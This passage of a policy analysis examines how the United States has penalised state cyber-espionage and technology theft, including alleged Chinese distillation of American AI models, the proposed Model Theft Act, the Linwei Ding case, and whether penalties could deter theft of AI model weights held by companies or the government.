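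The bill would require the government to investigate and publish, but not to penalise anyone. The committee could vote against a listing, and the president "may" impose sanctions. As introduced, the bill requires the Entity List vote only for attackers identified after the first assessment, so that requirement might not cover the companies that prompted the bill. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities", according to its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

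Despite its title, the bill is poorly suited to the theft of weights. Its opening statement lists weights among the things foreign adversaries might acquire, but its operative definition concerns "querying" that bypasses access controls, relies on false credentials or breaks the owner's terms. A hacker who copied the files from a server without querying the model might fall outside that definition.

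Supporters hoped to attach the Model Theft Act to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The Model Theft Act was not one of them, and it does not appear to have become law by then.

### The accusation against Moonshot

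In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with strong coding abilities. The White House then, for the first time, linked a specific Chinese model to distillation of a specific American one. Kratsios said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for the distillation and switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also accused it of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using such servers in Thailand.

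Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese companies carried out covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that China's commerce ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that harmed Chinese interests. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture.

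Kratsios did not publish the evidence, so nobody outside the government could judge how much Claude contributed to K3. Bessent also did not say when distillation becomes theft, which left room to take no action.

### What had followed by December

The Entity List is the clearest test of the US response. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, the Commerce Department added no companies to it between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, a period that covers the February disclosures, NSTM-4 and Bessent's threat. In November it added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six others. The official rule concerns chips rather than distillation. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason as a significant risk of "diversion of advanced computing commodities" to unauthorised users.

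One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex had paid for computing capacity from Megaspeed and other companies, which is enough to explain its listing. The listing need not have been a delayed response to Anthropic's September accusation of distillation against Alibaba. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* quotes Alibaba as denying that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

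A broader measure took effect on 19 November, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for Chinese companies to use clusters of advanced American chips equivalent to more than about 750 Nvidia H100s in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot was particularly exposed because it rents most of its computing power abroad. Without that access, it expected the gap between major models to grow from six months to a year or more.

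This could hurt Moonshot more than most of the sanctions on hacking contractors hurt their targets. But it is hard to count as a penalty for distillation, because the rule restricts Chinese developers whether or not they have distilled anything, and Moonshot could not escape it by stopping distillation. As a punishment for hacking, the 2018 tariffs had the same weakness.

### The trade-secret law of 2022

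The United States already had a sanctions law for trade secret theft, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 and President Biden signed in January 2023. It requires the president to report each year on foreign persons who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets belonging to "United States persons". The theft must have happened after the law took effect and must pose, or be likely to pose, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy.

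Once the president has identified a company, he must impose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing its property, blocking exports to it and cutting off loans. Individuals face a property freeze and a visa ban. The president still has discretion, because he decides who goes into the report and can waive the penalties in the national interest.

The act uses the Economic Espionage Act's definition of a trade secret, which requires secrecy and economic value. The weights of a closed commercial model easily meet both requirements, because the developer guards them closely and they would lose much of their value if competitors had them. A Chinese company that knowingly ran stolen weights could qualify as having benefited from the theft, even if an intelligence service stole them.

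Distillation is a harder case because the developer sells the model's answers to anyone who signs up. *The Case for Imposing Costs* calls it a "novel question" whether outputs collected in bulk count as trade secrets, and therefore prefers other legal powers. IAPS proposes that Congress settle the question by declaring that model extraction counts as significant theft of trade secrets.

Whether the act covers weights held on a government machine depends on who owns them. If the government holds a copy under licence from a company, the secret still belongs to the company, so the act should apply. The State Department used the act in a roughly similar case in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools. The broker had bought tools that an executive stole from an American defence contractor, which had made them for the US government and selected allies.

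It is less clear that the act would cover a model owned by the government. The act defines United States persons as citizens, permanent residents and entities organised under American law. A lawyer might argue that a federal agency is such an entity, but Congress was plainly thinking of businesses. The agency would also have to show that its weights had economic value, which would be easier for a general-purpose model than for one built to analyse satellite images.

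### Linwei Ding

The harshest known penalty for taking American AI technology went to an employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 he copied confidential files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but they did not include model weights.

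While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Prosecutors charged him with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage charges in 2025. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Each economic espionage count carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, the same maximum that the PLA officers faced.

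To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that the government had sent him. They relied partly on his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said he wanted to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. The conviction therefore mainly punished Ding rather than China, and it does not establish that China ordered the theft.

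Still, Ding's case shows how much punishment depends on whether the government can arrest the thief. The five PLA officers charged in 2014 stole more, from more companies, but the government could not arrest them as it could Ding, who worked in California. An employee or contractor who copied weights for a foreign state would be as exposed to arrest as Ding was, whether he worked for a company or a federal agency.

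In October 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over Google's trade secrets. If the sanctions concerned the files Ding took, they are the closest known precedent for penalising the buyers of stolen AI technology as well as the thief.

### Would sanctions work?

*The Case for Imposing Costs* argues that better detection alone will not stop distillation, because the gains are large and the companies that do it face almost no legal or commercial consequences. It proposes that the government first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then issue a new sanctions order aimed at proxy services, the staff involved and the companies' access to American cloud computing. If the distillation continued, the government would freeze the companies' property. At each stage, it would tell the companies what they had to do to have the measures lifted.

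*From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a later article by the same author, defends the discretion that the Model Theft Act gives the president, arguing that he can use sanctions as a bargaining tool only if he is free to delay them. This works only if the other side believes he might impose them. China had some reason to doubt that, since the administration had reportedly halted sanctions on the Ministry of State Security to protect the trade truce.

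IAPS also wants penalties but considers the government's plans incomplete. NSTM-4 did not specify which powers the administration would use or address the link between distillation and chips, though a developer needs chips to use the answers it collects. The Model Theft Act would not explicitly stop federal agencies from using models made by the companies it lists.

Other critics worry that the bill reaches too far. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the debate, describes objections to basing federal sanctions on breaches of a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Requiring a summary is particularly reasonable,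 because most of the published evidence comes from the accusers. American developers also face a familiar charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on material from the internet, often without its owners' permission.

The case of Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, gives a reason to doubt that the Entity List is effective. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, but it kept releasing competitive models, and in September 2026 Anthropic named it among the developers behind nearly 200 million suspected distillation exchanges. That total was about twelve times the figure Anthropic had given in February. Better detection and a longer list of suspects may explain part of the increase, but there is no sign that the public accusations deterred anyone.

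Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor as saying that "you can't stop software at the border" and should harden your defences instead. Johnson's (2026) *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* describes an October bill that took that approach. According to The Business Times, the companies' own safeguards helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model and slowed Moonshot's work. But one person familiar with Moonshot said it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil.

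## The cases compared: victim, attacker, scale and timing

Washington appears not to have imposed sanctions over distillation, even though the alleged victims were prominent American companies. That fits poorly with the idea that it punishes theft from companies and tolerates theft from its own agencies. The main hacking cases are a fairer test of this idea, because in those a state or its contractors broke into the victims' systems.

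In the table, months run from the first wide public report of an intrusion, or of the group behind it, to the first American penalty. For the PLA officers, that report was Mandiant's, and for APT10 it was the public warning of 2017. An indictment or a sanctions notice counts as public attribution. Rupp and Paulus (2023) compared several countries in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* and found that governments use both to attribute operations, alongside political statements and technical warnings. "Partial" means that officials pointed to China without formally accusing it.

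| Case | Victim | Attacker | US public attribution | Penalty | Whom it reached | Months to first penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Rain, early 2000s | Government and contractors | China | No | None | – | – |
| White House and State Department, 2014 | Government | Russia | No | None | – | – |
| PLA indictment, 2014 | Companies and a union | China | Yes | Charges | Five officers | 15 |
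| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Company | North Korea | Yes | Sanctions | State bodies and officials | 1 |
| OPM, 2015 | Government | China | Partial | None | – | – |
| Election hacking, 2016 | Party organisations | Russia | Yes | Sanctions, expulsions | Intelligence agencies, officers, diplomats, firms | 6 |
| Equifax, 2017 | Company | China | Yes | Charges | Four PLA members | 29 |
| APT10, charged in 2018 | Both | China | Yes | Charges | Two hackers at a contractor | 20 |
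| SolarWinds, 2020 | Both | Russia | Yes | Sanctions, expulsions, limits on lending | The state, officials, firms | 4 |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Both, mostly private | China | Yes | Public criticism only | – | – |
| Officials' email, 2023 | Government | China | Partial | None | – | – |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Companies | China | Yes | Sanctions | One contractor | 4 |
| Treasury, 2024 | Government | China | Yes | Sanctions, later charges | One hacker, later a data broker and his company | Under 1 |
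| QScan and QTRouter, 2024 intrusions | Both | China | Yes | Seizure of domains | One contractor | Under 1 |

The cases seem to confirm the idea when sorted by victim. All four cases with only private victims led to a penalty. So did three of the five with both company and government victims, not counting the criticism over Exchange as a penalty. Only one of the four with only government victims did. However, several of the company cases are well known because they led to a penalty. For example, few people outside Westinghouse would know what it lost if prosecutors had not charged the men who took it.

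The severity of the penalty depends much more on the attacker than on the victim. Penalties for Russian and North Korean hacking reached government agencies, senior officials or state borrowing. Penalties for Chinese hacking reached only individual officers, hackers and contractors, whoever the victim was.

Timing depends mainly on the type of penalty. Sanctions took six months at most, while criminal charges took 15 to 29 months because prosecutors need evidence they can show a court. A thief who has not been penalised a year after a theft may therefore still be charged. The OPM hackers have almost certainly escaped punishment, since more than eleven years have passed.

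### Same country, different victim

The best evidence that the victim mattered is that the United States charged the PLA officers but, 14 months later, decided not to accuse China over OPM. Obama was president both times, and China could retaliate against American companies in either case. The OPM theft also did more harm to national security than anything in the indictment, so a government that matched its response to the damage would have done more about OPM.

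The PLA unit and OPM cases differed in the purpose of the theft and the available evidence, as well as in the victim. Mandiant had already published technical evidence against the PLA unit, while officials feared that a public case over OPM would reveal their intercepts. The Equifax charges suggest that a corporate victim makes a penalty more likely even when the theft looks like traditional espionage. But those charges came under a different president, more than four years after the OPM decision, when prosecutors were charging foreign hackers far more often.

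Calling China "the same attacker" is also a simplification, since investigators did not connect Unit 61398 with the OPM theft. Chesney raised a similar problem over SolarWinds when he asked whether the SVR should be held responsible for the GRU's destructive record. Sanctions on a state's borrowing penalise the whole state regardless of which agency was responsible, unlike an indictment of five named officers.

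In January 2025 the difference between the penalties for hacking government and corporate targets largely disappeared. On the same day, the Treasury Department imposed the same kind of sanctions on Yin Kecheng, for the breach of its own network, and on a Salt Typhoon contractor, for the group's theft from phone companies. Both sets of hackers had ties to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). Under the earlier pattern, Yin should have escaped sanctions because his target was a government agency. Instead, Treasury sanctioned him within three weeks of the breach becoming public, compared with about four months for Salt Typhoon's contractor.

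Salt Typhoon also took far more data than the hackers who breached the Treasury Department, and the Treasury is an unusual victim because it can impose sanctions itself. The government might not have responded so quickly to a breach at the Agriculture Department. Even with these differences, the two cases are strong evidence against any fixed rule that theft from the government goes unpunished.

### Similar victims, different country

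OPM and SolarWinds both involved spies who copied government records and, as far as anyone knows, gave nothing to companies at home. The United States publicly accused and sanctioned Russia over SolarWinds, but did neither to China over OPM. The attacker's identity may explain the different responses, but the cases differed in too many other ways to tell. By the time of the SolarWinds sanctions, Biden had replaced Obama, the SVR had planted its backdoor in thousands of networks, and about 100 companies were victims along with the agencies. The sanctions also covered election interference. The safest conclusion is that by 2021 a state could no longer count on escaping a penalty for hacking regarded as traditional espionage.

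SolarWinds and Exchange are a much closer match. Both responses came in 2021 from the same president and advisers. Both campaigns hit companies as well as public bodies and spread far beyond the spies' intended targets, and Washington publicly blamed a civilian intelligence service or its hackers for each. The Exchange campaign did more of what officials had complained about in April, yet only Russia faced sanctions. This is the best evidence that the attacker's identity mattered.

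SolarWinds also drew more publicity than Exchange, as Chesney noted. Hodgson and colleagues recall that Senator Richard Durbin called the SolarWinds operation virtually a declaration of war, and that Senator Mitt Romney compared it with Russian bombers flying undetected over the whole country. A president who did nothing after that would have looked weak, and Biden never faced the same pressure over Exchange. Economic exposure to China and the difference in publicity could both explain the milder response to Exchange, so these two cases cannot show how much each contributed.

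### Weighing the explanations

Reciprocity, the fear of condemning what American agencies also do, explains the record before 2016 well. One former official told Hodgson and colleagues that the United States lacks the standing to take countermeasures against countries that spy on it. Reciprocity also explains why Russia escaped a penalty for the 2014 breach of the White House, even though the United States was already sanctioning it over Crimea and had little trade to protect. But American agencies were still spying in 2021 and 2025, when the government imposed sanctions anyway. Officials seem able to set the argument aside when they have another reason to act.

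Fear of exposing sources influenced the OPM decision. It explains other cases less well, because American officials have since named the SVR with high confidence, in 2021, without publishing intercepts, and they can often rely on evidence that security firms have already made public. This may slightly favour corporate victims, since a company's hired investigators can publish what they find, while an agency's evidence may come from the NSA.

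The scale of a breach is a poor guide to whether it was penalised. The largest theft of government records drew no public penalty, but the much smaller Treasury breach did. Considering whether an attack was indiscriminate helps explain the response to SolarWinds but not to Exchange. The connection between severity and response also seems weak in Europe. Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp's *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* graded incidents against European Union members between 2022 and 2024 by intensity, based on factors such as how long services were down and how sensitive the stolen data were. Governments responded politically to 19.4% of incidents in the lowest category, 25.5% in the next and 33.3% in category 6, but less often to those in the middle. Brief attacks on government websites do little damage, but they are publicly visible, so ministers feel they have to comment. Most of these responses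 were not penalties, so the finding supports Chesney's point about publicity only indirectly.

The attacker's economic leverage best explains how severe a penalty is. Criminal charges cost American business little, while sanctions can cost it a great deal, and the two have been used differently against China. In Hinck and Maurer's count of criminal cases, China was level with Iran and just ahead of Russia. Sanctions were distributed very differently. In *Unpacking US Cyber Sanctions*, a brief from the think tank Third Way, Peters counts 35 occasions up to December 2020 on which the United States imposed sanctions over malicious cyber activity. These sanctions had more than 300 targets, most of them linked to Iran, North Korea or Russia. Only two Chinese citizens had faced sanctions for carrying out such activity themselves, and neither had suspected ties to the Chinese government.

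So the United States readily accused Chinese hackers but was much less willing to risk a trade dispute with China. The sanctions it dropped in 2018 and 2025 fit this pattern. Its sanctions on contractors from 2024 onwards are also consistent with it, because a small security company in Chengdu or Wuhan matters little to trade between the two countries.

Peters reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that sanctions have worked better when the target already depended on the United States, for example for aid or military support. A target that the United States also depends on, such as China, can retaliate. The United States may therefore be least willing to impose the sanctions most likely to change China's behaviour.

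The law explains little of the difference in US responses, because presidents changed it when they wanted to act, as Obama did in 2016 and Biden did in 2021 and 2025. Throughout this period, prosecutors could have charged people with theft from government computers. A missing legal power is at most a reason for delay, though an administration that would rather not act can easily use it as an excuse.

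Which president was in office does not explain much either, since Obama, Biden and Trump each penalised some intrusions and held back over others that were at least as serious. The time left in office may matter more. Obama penalised Russia in his last month and Biden sanctioned Yin in his last week. Two cases are not enough to show a pattern, but outgoing presidents have an obvious incentive to act late, because their successors would have to deal with any retaliation.

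Together, the explanations fit two separate decisions. Whether to impose any public penalty used to depend heavily on the victim and the purpose of the theft, but has depended on them much less since 2021. The severity of the penalty has depended mainly on how the attacker could retaliate. No official policy connects the two decisions. Hodgson and colleagues found that officials improvised a response to each Russian intrusion, apparently without considering the earlier ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* notes that the United States has never published a list of possible responses, and that such a list would deter attackers only if the government followed it consistently.

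### Secret responses

Every "none" in the table means that nothing happened publicly. The American response to Agent.btz was classified at the time, and Hodgson and colleagues note that outsiders could easily have concluded that the government was doing less than it was. Hodgson and colleagues also could not tell from public records what the FBI and Army investigations of Titan Rain had led to. Obama's aides discussed covert options after the OPM breach, and Biden's aides promised "unseen" measures after SolarWinds. Any of these cases may have included a penalty that only the attacker noticed.

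This probably makes the difference between victims look larger than it was. When a foreign service steals from an American agency, the people most directly concerned are intelligence officers, who can respond in secret and usually prefer to. A company in the same position wants prosecutors, trade officials and newspapers to take up its case. If the United States secretly retaliated for the OPM theft, it penalised China for both thefts, and the PLA indictment differed mainly in being public.

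Incident datasets can't fill this gap. The largest public one is the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University. It collects cases from government reports, security firms and the press. *2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, 2024), which summarises that year's entries, lists five operations by American state or state-affiliated groups and 41 by North Korean ones. Four of the five American operations were FBI actions against hacking networks. These counts don't measure how much each country hacked, because the dataset includes only operations that someone made public. It would not include a secret American reprisal against the SVR or the MSS.

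### How often any penalty follows

Companies that lose secrets to a foreign state rarely see anyone punished for it. Mandiant traced thefts from at least 141 organisations to Unit 61398, while the indictment covers six victims. Even if all six were on Mandiant's list, about 96% of the organisations on it never appeared in a charge. This comparison is a little unfair, because an indictment penalises the unit as a whole and prosecutors need only a few solid examples. But a company that expected the same treatment as the victims in the PLA case would usually have been wrong.

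In 2023 EuRepoC recorded 895 new operations worldwide by states, criminals and activists. According to Bund and colleagues, 108 (12%) drew a political response and 148 (16.5%) a legal one. Few of these responses were penalties. Of the 35 operations to which the United States responded politically, 24 led to preventive measures, such as security warnings. Most legal responses worldwide were reports that police had opened an investigation, and only a few led to arrests.

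Two of the 895 operations, or about 0.2%, led to economic sanctions, both imposed by the United States. Many of the other operations were carried out by criminals and activists, who are sanctioned less often, so a fairer comparison uses only the 163 operations by state or state-affiliated groups from the six countries listed. About 1% of those led to sanctions.

Both sanctioned operations spied on the American government. In 2022 Callisto, a Russian state-sponsored group, sent deceptive emails to the Energy Department and several defence institutions. The sanctions against it are further evidence that the old tolerance for traditional espionage had weakened before the Treasury case, at least for Russia. But the spying may not have been the only reason for them, because in December 2023 the United States and Britain also sanctioned the group for interfering in British politics.

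A lack of public attribution rules out many penalties before anyone discusses them. Bund and colleagues count 262 operations against American targets in 2023, of which the US government publicly attributed 11%. Governments took about two months longer than security firms to say who was responsible. All four sets of cyber sanctions that the European Union had adopted by 2024 followed public attributions by its members or other countries, according to the 2024 EuRepoC summary.

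A single year's figures understate the eventual number of penalties, because charges often come one or two years after a breach becomes public. Undetected and unattributed operations make penalties look more common than they are. In the 2023 data, intrusions in which the hackers gained access but did nothing further became public after 12.8 months on average, and some presumably never do. Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, think Chinese hacking has many more victims than the data suggest. EuRepoC often has to record a campaign against hundreds of organisations as one operation, and some Chinese groups may be using ransomware to pass as criminals.

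The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* covers only state-sponsored operations, so it fits the question better. It began with nearly 200 incidents since 2005 and added 76 for 2019 alone. The 24 criminal cases that Hinck and Maurer found by early 2020 are few by comparison, and some of those had only foreign victims or concerned influence campaigns. Many of the tracked operations had no American victims either, so dividing one number by the other would not give a true rate. Even so, most publicly known state intrusions into American networks probably lead to no public penalty, and sanctions in particular seem rare.

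The Council on Foreign Relations tracker has a field for how the victim's government responded. It marks the response to Allanite, a suspected Russian group that spied on American and British power companies, as "unknown", although the entry mentions an official American warning. Other entries leave the field blank. Counting these entries as cases without a penalty would confuse missing information with inaction. In *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, Segal complained of this lack of good data, including data on which attacks warrant a foreign policy response.

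None of these counts compares penalties for thefts from companies with penalties for thefts from the government while holding the attacker constant. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* could support such a study. It covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 and codes each for up to 60 political, legal and technical variables. A researcher could take the operations by Chinese state groups against American targets, divide them by type of victim, and see how many led to charges or sanctions within three years. The results would leave out secret retaliation but include the many corporate thefts that people have forgotten because nothing happened afterwards.

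## What a state that stole government-held model weights could expect

None of the cases compared so far involved AI model weights, so a forecast must be based on thefts of other things, such as reactor designs, personnel files and officials' email. The best guide among these depends partly on who was holding the weights.

### Three custody arrangements

AI companies normally keep their weights on machines they own or rent, but the government can still have a large say in who uses the models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An order of 2 June had already asked developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a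 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The order described this as voluntary. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published its framework in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Officials can decide who may use a model without holding a copy, and can test it through the developer's own service, so a thief would still have to steal the weights from the company.

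In a second arrangement, a company's weights sit on a government machine. The clearest public example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which announced on 30 January 2025 that OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* adds that the company would work with Microsoft, and that researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the model.

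Joshua Keating (2026), in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. According to the laboratory, its Venado supercomputer was on a classified network by the end of August and running o3 for national security research, including work on how plutonium ages. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet.

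o3 was a commercial product, so OpenAI must have kept the weights on its own systems too. A spy who wanted the model could choose whichever copy was easier to reach. Putting a copy behind the laboratory's fence did nothing to protect the other one, and it created one more place to steal from.

The third arrangement is a model that the government owns outright. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it has a team of more than 100 data scientists developing AI models with specialised data. In September 2026 the Energy Department chose Brookhaven National Laboratory to lead a three-year project on a model of the electric grid. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* values the award at $14.2 million. Frontier developers spend far more than that on a single model, and there is no public sign that the government owns a comparable one. A division leader at Los Alamos told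 Vox, "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

The theft of a government-owned model could still be a serious loss. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and Vox reports that the laboratory now uses the results as training data for AI. A model trained on such data may retain some of it in its weights. If so, a thief would get nuclear secrets along with the model.

This third category would become much larger if the United States started a national AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, public-private partnerships and government-led coalitions as possible forms. Under nationalisation, the government would own the weights. In a partnership, ownership would depend on the contract. Ownership matters because the 2022 trade-secret sanctions law protects the secrets of American companies more clearly than those of federal agencies.

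### Would government custody deter a thief?

The main argument for a national AI project is that companies cannot keep spies out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It cites a recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that AI companies compare their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than "key national defense projects". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

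All of this supports deterrence by denial, but it reveals little about what would happen to a spy who succeeded. A reasonable case for deterrence by punishment can be pieced together from several points. A president who had declared AI a national project would find it hard to dismiss a theft from it as one company's misfortune. Investigators would not need a company's cooperation, and the agencies guarding the project would already be watching the foreign intelligence services most likely to steal from it. The victim also would not be a business that might urge the White House to be lenient in order to protect its sales in China.

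Aschenbrenner favours harsher punishment than most. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on American data centres. Unlike a strike, copying weights destroys nothing, so a nuclear threat to deter it would be very hard to believe.

There is also a case for expecting a milder response, based on how Washington has treated spying on its own agencies. Stealing weights from the government rather than a company looks more like traditional espionage, which American officials have been slowest to penalise. American agencies would presumably like to copy a Chinese government model, so officials would again worry about looking hypocritical if they punished the theft. An agency can also classify the theft, whereas a company can disclose it, and if it is classified, nobody outside the government is in a position to demand a response.

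Government custody might also increase the incentive to steal the weights. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a single project would offer thieves less "surface area" and probably make the weights harder to steal. But the essay says the project might also prompt China to try harder to steal them, since the United States would have shown how much it valued the technology. It also raises the possibility that China would try to slow the project by other means, such as blockading Taiwan. *Safety Features* warns that a careless or poorly secured central project could do more damage to national security than leaving development to companies.

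Both sides can be right, because they are mostly discussing different things. The surface-area argument has some merit, since a thief facing several projects needs to breach only the weakest, and a well-guarded national project would probably make theft less likely to succeed. But past cases give little reason to think that government custody would increase the penalty for a successful theft, and some reason to think it would reduce the penalty.

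### How Washington might class the theft

Officials could call the theft traditional espionage. A model that helps nuclear weapons designers is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, and the national laboratories have been targets for decades. Hodgson and colleagues mention a Chinese intrusion into the laboratories in 2007, and they list the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for Los Alamos, among the victims of SolarWinds.

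Under this label, the likely US response to China is a private protest and a good deal of repair work. Since 2024, the response might also include sanctions on a contractor or a named hacker, as it did after the Treasury breach. The response to the closest precedent, the Energy Department intrusions of 2024, was milder, with the FBI seizing a contractor's internet domains two years later. Russia could expect a harsher response, perhaps expulsions and sanctions on the agency responsible, although Washington has few sanctions left to add.

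The theft would become commercial espionage if the state that stole the weights passed them to its companies to give them an advantage. A Chinese theft for that purpose would break the promise Xi made in 2015. The United States would probably bring criminal charges against the hackers, though slowly. It could also sanction the company that used the model or restrict its access to American technology, but the earlier retreats over trade make this less certain.

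It would be hard to prove that a company had received stolen weights. The company could keep training the model until its answers no longer resembled the original's, and it would never have to admit where the weights came from. Even in the Westinghouse case, prosecutors did not describe anyone handing the stolen designs to the state-owned company. An intelligence service could also use the model for a year before sharing it, and the theft would look like ordinary spying during that time.

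Officials might instead decide that the country had lost a strategic capability. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which a company insider helps a foreign power steal the weights of a powerful system. The foreign power uses the system to build stronger ones, then either loses control of them or uses them as weapons against other countries. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, says that the theft of a frontier model would be "disastrous", particularly if later models proved more useful to armed forces.

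A government that believed this would care more about stopping the thief from using the model than about punishing the theft. It might try to delete the stolen copies, cut off the thief's supply of chips or sabotage its data centres. None of the past cases is a clear precedent for that, though the nearest is probably the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts the cost of the aircraft's intellectual property at more than $50 billion, and describes how Chinese hackers reached it through less secure companies working on the project. China then built a similar aircraft. The best-known American penalty was the conviction of Su Bin, the businessman arrested in Canada, which was small compared with the loss.

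The choice between these labels would depend partly on the administration's policy goals. The Biden administration played down the espionage label for SolarWinds when it wanted to sanction Russia. An administration that wanted to protect a trade truce would have an incentive to emphasise that label instead. If China stole today's models from a government machine, traditional espionage seems the most likely label, because it would require the least response from the United States.

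### A worked example

A rough calculation helps to show how large a penalty would have to be. To a state that is considering a theft, the penalty it should expect is:

Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of a penalty once attributed × size of the penalty

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the victim has a 50% chance of noticing the theft, a 50% chance of publicly naming the thief if it notices, and a 40% chance of imposing a penalty if it names him. The chance of any penalty is then 10%. If the penalty would cost the thief's government $100 million, which is probably more than any American sanction on a hacking contractor has cost China, the expected penalty is $10 million.

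A state that stole the weights would save the cost of building the model itself. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. If the stolen model would cost $1 billion to build, the theft would save a hundred times the expected penalty. To cancel out that saving, the penalty would have to be $10 billion, which is $1 billion divided by the 0.1 combined chance of being penalised.

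Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the starting case | Chance of any penalty | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10 billion |
| Detection rises to 90% | 18% | $5.6 billion |
| Detection falls to 10% | 2% | $50 billion |
| Attribution rises to 90% | 18% | $5.6 billion |
| Attribution falls to 11% | 2.2% | $45 billion |
| Penalty once attributed rises to 80% | 20% | $5 billion |
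| Penalty once attributed falls to 10% | 2.5% | $40 billion |
| Building cost falls to $200 million | 10% | $2 billion |
| Building cost rises to $5 billion | 10% | $50 billion |

The 11% comes from the share of known operations against American targets in 2023 that the US government publicly attributed. The 40% is harder to support with data. Nine of the ten publicly attributed cases in the earlier comparison led to a penalty, but they are famous cases, and the comparison counts an indictment as an attribution. The true figure for an ordinary intrusion must be far lower.

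Even if all three probabilities rose to 100%, the penalty would still have to match the full $1 billion cost of building the model. If the 2021 limits on lending to Russia had raised interest on the entire $185 billion market in rouble bonds by a full percentage point, which nobody claimed, they would have cost Russia about $1.9 billion a year. At that rate, reaching $10 billion would have taken more than five years.

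The formula also treats the chance of a penalty and its size as independent, but in practice larger penalties are less likely. A $10 billion penalty, unlike an indictment, would invite retaliation on a similar scale, so a president would be much less likely to impose it. If the chance of such a penalty fell from 40% to 5%, the break-even figure would rise to $80 billion, and a penalty of that size would be less likely still. Against a country with China's leverage, there may be no realistic penalty that reaches the break-even figure.

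The gain from stealing a model is also uncertain. A state whose own developers are only months behind saves less than the full cost of building one, because it would soon have a similar model anyway. A state that could never build one gains far more, provided it has the chips to run what it steals. North Korea would be in that position, and it has little economic means of retaliating. Deterrence is therefore not hopeless in every case, but it looks hardest with China, which has the skills to steal a model, the companies to use it and the means to retaliate.

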